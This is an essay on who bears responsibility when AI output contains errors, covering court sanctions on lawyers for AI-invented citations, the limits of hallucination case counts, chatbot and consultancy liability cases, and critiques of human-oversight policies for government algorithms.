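In 2026, US judges imposed penalties ranging from a training course to the loss of a case. A federal judge in Maine told a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and write clear procedures for her firm (Bloomberg Law, *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge*, 2026). A judge in Pennsylvania penalized two lawyers for at least eight invented citations. One had to pay $4,000 to a nonprofit legal service, and the other had to share his firm's new AI policy with a lawyers' group as a lesson for its members (Bloomberg Law, *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine*, 2026).

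A New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over a brief in a trip-and-fall case (Mealey's, *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions*, 2026). The lawyer admitted that he hadn't verified the AI's research (Loudon, *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing*, 2026).

Some judges went further. One barred a California lawyer from representing his clients in a Massachusetts insurance dispute and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*). In New York, a federal judge imposed sanctions that ended a case, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI (Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). Unlike a fine paid to the court, this payment compensates the people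 who did the checking.

When several lawyers sign the same document, judges have to divide the responsibility. In *Lexos v. Overstock*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings with false authorities had broken the rules. It released one from further sanctions and set the others' penalties according to their roles. A judge in Delaware's federal court found three lawyers in violation but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two. The third was local counsel, who had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility for it anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

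Having more people sign a document does not guarantee that it gets more checks. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, a law firm's blog post, describes a brief with 58 citations, one of them invented by ChatGPT. The partner who drafted it knew that other partners would review it, and they did. But the lead lawyer told the court that he did not see checking the cases as part of his final review.

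### A firm with a policy and trained staff

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 dispute over legal fees in Delaware's Court of Chancery, the lawyer who signed a faulty brief worked for a large firm that had taken the usual precautions.

According to Will's (2026) order in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026 that a lawyer had revised with generative AI. Five days later, their opponents pointed out that it contained invented citations, invented quotations and false statements of law. The next day, the lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected version.

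The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the brief still cited a real case, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for a general principle about the financial interests of people who run companies. The case is about someone using company money for personal benefit and doesn't contain that principle. A check that only confirmed the case existed would have missed the error.

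Vice Chancellor Lori Will held that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable", so a lawyer cannot discharge it by relying on a paralegal, let alone on an AI program. She ordered the lawyer and the firm to explain themselves. Her questions would suit any organisation after an error of this kind:

- Who entered the prompts, and how did the output get into the document?
- What instructions did the person checking the citations receive, and what tools did they use?
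- Did anyone put that person's corrections into the final version?
- When someone reported the errors, did the author go back to the sources?
- What did the organisation's AI policy require, and how did staff learn about it?

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes her final decision in November. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of an AI search tool that the firm had not approved for general use. He asked a junior lawyer and a paralegal to check the citations, then filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself or rechecking the citations after their review. Under firm rules dating from July 2025, an experienced lawyer had to check anything AI produced for errors and gaps. Over 200 people at the firm had also taken its course on AI ethics.

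Will ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself. The Maine judge had prescribed training for the same kind of failure, but Will did not, because this lawyer had already taken several courses and led training at the firm.

The firm paid nothing. The court's rules make a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances, and Will decided that the firm's policy and training qualified. That seems fair to a firm whose AI lead ignored its rules, but the decision rewards firms for having a policy and training people, whether or not anyone tests that they check their work. It will also be hard to call such policies exceptional once most large firms have them.

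How people respond to a reported error can harm them more than the error itself. Brinsa describes a US federal prosecutor who filed invented quotations, then told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake and did not mention AI. The Justice Department's misconduct office found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour and referred the matter for possible discipline.

### What the number of cases measures

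Charlotin counts decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The 2025 figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), and the latest figure comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

| Date | Cases in the database |
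|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

New cases apparently became rarer in 2026, so the rising running total doesn't show that sanctions don't work. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to 23 November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

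Some of this fall may disappear as Charlotin adds more cases from recent quarters. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 690 in mid-December 2025, so he probably added many of the older cases later. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools, not to lawyers checking more.

The number of cases in a given period depends on four things:

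cases = N × h × m × r

where

- N is the number of filings that people prepare with AI
- h is the share of AI drafts that contain a false authority
- m is the share of those drafts that people file without fixing the error
- r is the share of the resulting filings that a court notices and a database records

Sanctions are mainly meant to reduce m by making people check. The invented figures below show how little we can learn about m from the number of cases.

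| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings (N) | 100,000 | 300,000 | 400,000 |
| Drafts with a false authority (h) | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Filed without fixing it (m) | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Noticed and recorded (r) | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Cases | 200 | 600 | 480 |

In year 2, people miss half as many of the errors in their drafts, but the number of cases triples because more people use AI and courts notice more of the errors. In year 3, people check less well, but the number of cases falls because the models have improved.

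eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in 2025, because people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. That argument would be stronger if courts went back over old filings. They mostly look at the documents in front of them, so better detection would chiefly add new cases. Nor does it rule out growth in AI use.

The counts also include people who are not subject to professional discipline. The barrister Matthew Lee keeps a separate UK collection of confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. When it reached 100 entries, 64% involved people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% involved lawyers acting for others (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more errors, because nobody knows how many filings each group prepared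 with AI.

It isn't always clear that AI caused the error, either. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a brief whose author denied using generative AI. The court did not establish where the citations came from and held that lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that another tracker still listed the case as an AI incident. Whether AI caused the error hardly matters to the client or the court, but it matters to anyone using the count to judge AI policy.

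### What would show that sanctions deter people

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers have checked properly, because these databases don't record correct citations. Charlotin told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". He may well be right, but the rate of such cases can't be calculated without knowing the total number of AI-assisted filings.

Courts could learn more by looking up every citation in a random sample of filings each year, whether or not an opponent had complained. Changes in how often false citations are noticed would then not affect the results. If 1% of filings contained a false authority, a court system would need to check about 4,700 filings before a new penalty and another 4,700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%. Software could look up the citations first, and people could then confirm the ones it failed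 to find and read some of the real cases to catch errors like the one in *Leiske*.

A fall in that rate might still be due to better models rather than discipline. Researchers could test this by comparing lawyers with people representing themselves, who may use similar chatbots but have no licence to lose. If false citations became rarer much faster among lawyers, discipline would be a plausible reason. But lawyers also have better tools, so a comparison between places that introduced penalties at different times would be more convincing. Florida's new rule on what a signature certifies would be a good opportunity for one.

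Measuring how many people use AI is harder. Brinsa describes a Stanford study that looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in 127,518 civil complaints from four county courts. Software that detects such signs can cast doubt on who wrote a document, but it can't show whether the author checked it.

### Responsibility outside court filings

No professional signs a chatbot's answer to a customer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man whose grandmother had died asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for the reduced fare after buying his ticket. A tribunal in British Columbia awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that a customer had no reason to know that one part of the website was more reliable than another.

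This puts the duty to check on the organisation, whereas AI companies try to put it on the user through their terms. One small-claims decision doesn't bind other courts, but Blanchard and colleagues see the same principle in the sanctions on lawyers. They conclude that responsibility seems to depend on how organisations and professionals verify AI output, not merely on whether they warned that it might be wrong.

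A client can also recover money from a firm that sells it unchecked work. In 2025, the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report to Australia's employment department on a system that penalises benefit recipients who miss their obligations. The report cost about A$440,000. An academic noticed that it cited publications that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee and issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of a generative AI model. The department said the findings and recommendations had not changed.

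The refund made the supplier bear part of the cost, but the department had already published the report. A client who buys expertise can't repeat all the work, but it can ask for the sources and look up some of them before paying.

Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes a British case from the same year in which a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with the mother of an assault victim and asked for a personal statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal refused to let the offender challenge his four-year sentence, but condemned this way of preparing a witness's statement. The officer was taken off frontline duties.

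Checking the statement's facts against the transcript would not have solved the problem, because the officer had asked for a text designed to manipulate the reader. The officer chose the tool and wrote the prompt, so holding the officer responsible seems fair. Holding an employee responsible is harder to justify when the employer chooses the tool and decides how long the employee has to check its output.

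### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person working in a complex automated system can take the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected after the plane's speed sensors iced over, and the pilots suddenly had to fly manually in a confusing situation. Accounts of the crash emphasised their mistakes more than the design that had left them with so little practice and information.

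Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and compared them with research on whether people can do so. The argument has three steps:

1. People mostly cannot perform the oversight that these policies require of them.
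2. The policies nevertheless make it seem safe to use flawed or controversial tools.
3. When a tool causes harm, agencies and suppliers can point to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

On this view, ineffective review can be worse than no review, because an agency might not have risked using the tool without that review. Green therefore wants an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to show that using one is appropriate at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed and approved that justification.

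Much of the evidence in earlier sections supports Green's first step. Physicians and recruiters often followed bad advice, but people reviewing text with good sources and enough time may do much better. The third step describes an incentive, and showing how often agencies act on it would require records of who lost their job or paid damages.

Defenders of the strict rule can reply that it gives professionals no new duty. The Nebraska court's decision illustrates that lawyers had to cite real law before chatbots existed, and the court in *Mata* held that a fake opinion is not "existing law". A lawyer who can't verify an AI's work can do the research another way, and nobody made the lawyer in *Leiske* use an unapproved tool.

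But avoiding AI is becoming harder. A British legal taskforce has warned that lawyers who refuse to use it may also face liability, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, and clients increasingly expect them to use it. People can also use AI without choosing to. In 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. She could still have looked up the case before citing it, so lawyers have a duty to verify even when they can't avoid AI.

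### A lawyer with a database and a clerk with six minutes

Suppose a lawyer has a brief with 20 citations and access to a database of judgments. Looking up the cases takes two minutes each, or 40 minutes. Reading the relevant passages takes another ten minutes each, so a proper check takes four hours. If he can't find a case, he can delete the citation. He can charge for the time, ask for an extension or refuse to sign.

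The strict duty suits a lawyer well because he can find the errors, but to do so he must read the judgments themselves. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Magesh and colleagues in which specialised AI tools for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents. Omissions are still hard to catch, because a list of citations doesn't show which cases are missing.

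Elish's objection is weak here. By calling the duty nondelegable, Will prevented the signing lawyer from shifting the blame to a paralegal. The objection is stronger for local counsel who receive a document just before the deadline, and the Delaware judge took that into account when sparing one of them a fine.

Suppose a benefits clerk has six minutes per case to approve or reject an AI tool's recommendation. In a seven-hour day she handles 70 cases, or 15,400 in a working year of 220 days. If the tool is wrong in 5% of cases, 770 of its recommendations are wrong. A careful review takes 20 minutes and catches 60% of errors, while a six-minute review catches 20%, so she catches 154 of the errors and misses 616. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how little even a diligent clerk can achieve in the time allowed.

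| What the clerk does | Cases she reviews | Errors she catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spends six minutes on every case | 15,400 | 154 | 616 |
| Reviews as many as she can carefully and approves the rest | 4,620 | 139 | 631 |

More than 600 wrong decisions get through either way. Carefully reviewing every case would take more than three clerks. The clerk didn't choose the tool, and she can't refuse to use it without refusing the job. If her employer disciplines her for one of those 616 errors, it punishes her for something its own schedule made almost certain.

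The duty that professionals already owe assumes that a person can meet it, so it does not make her responsible for checks she had no time to do. She can still answer for what she controls, such as approving a case without opening it when she had time to look, or ignoring an obvious contradiction. The manager who set the six minutes should answer for the rest, and the agency should compensate the applicants, as Air Canada had to.

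Green's proposal would deal with the problem before anyone lost a benefit. The agency would plant errors in a trial and measure what share of them clerks caught in six minutes. If clerks caught only 20%, the agency could not present their review as a safeguard. It would have to allow more time, improve the tool, use the tool for fewer decisions or abandon it.

A fair trial would also measure how many mistakes clerks make without the tool. Otherwise the agency might reject a tool that was better than the existing process, or keep a bad process because nobody had required evidence for it. Not every use of AI justifies a public review. A council consultation before an employee uses AI to draft a meeting agenda would waste time, but the case for review is stronger when a tool recommends denying someone income.
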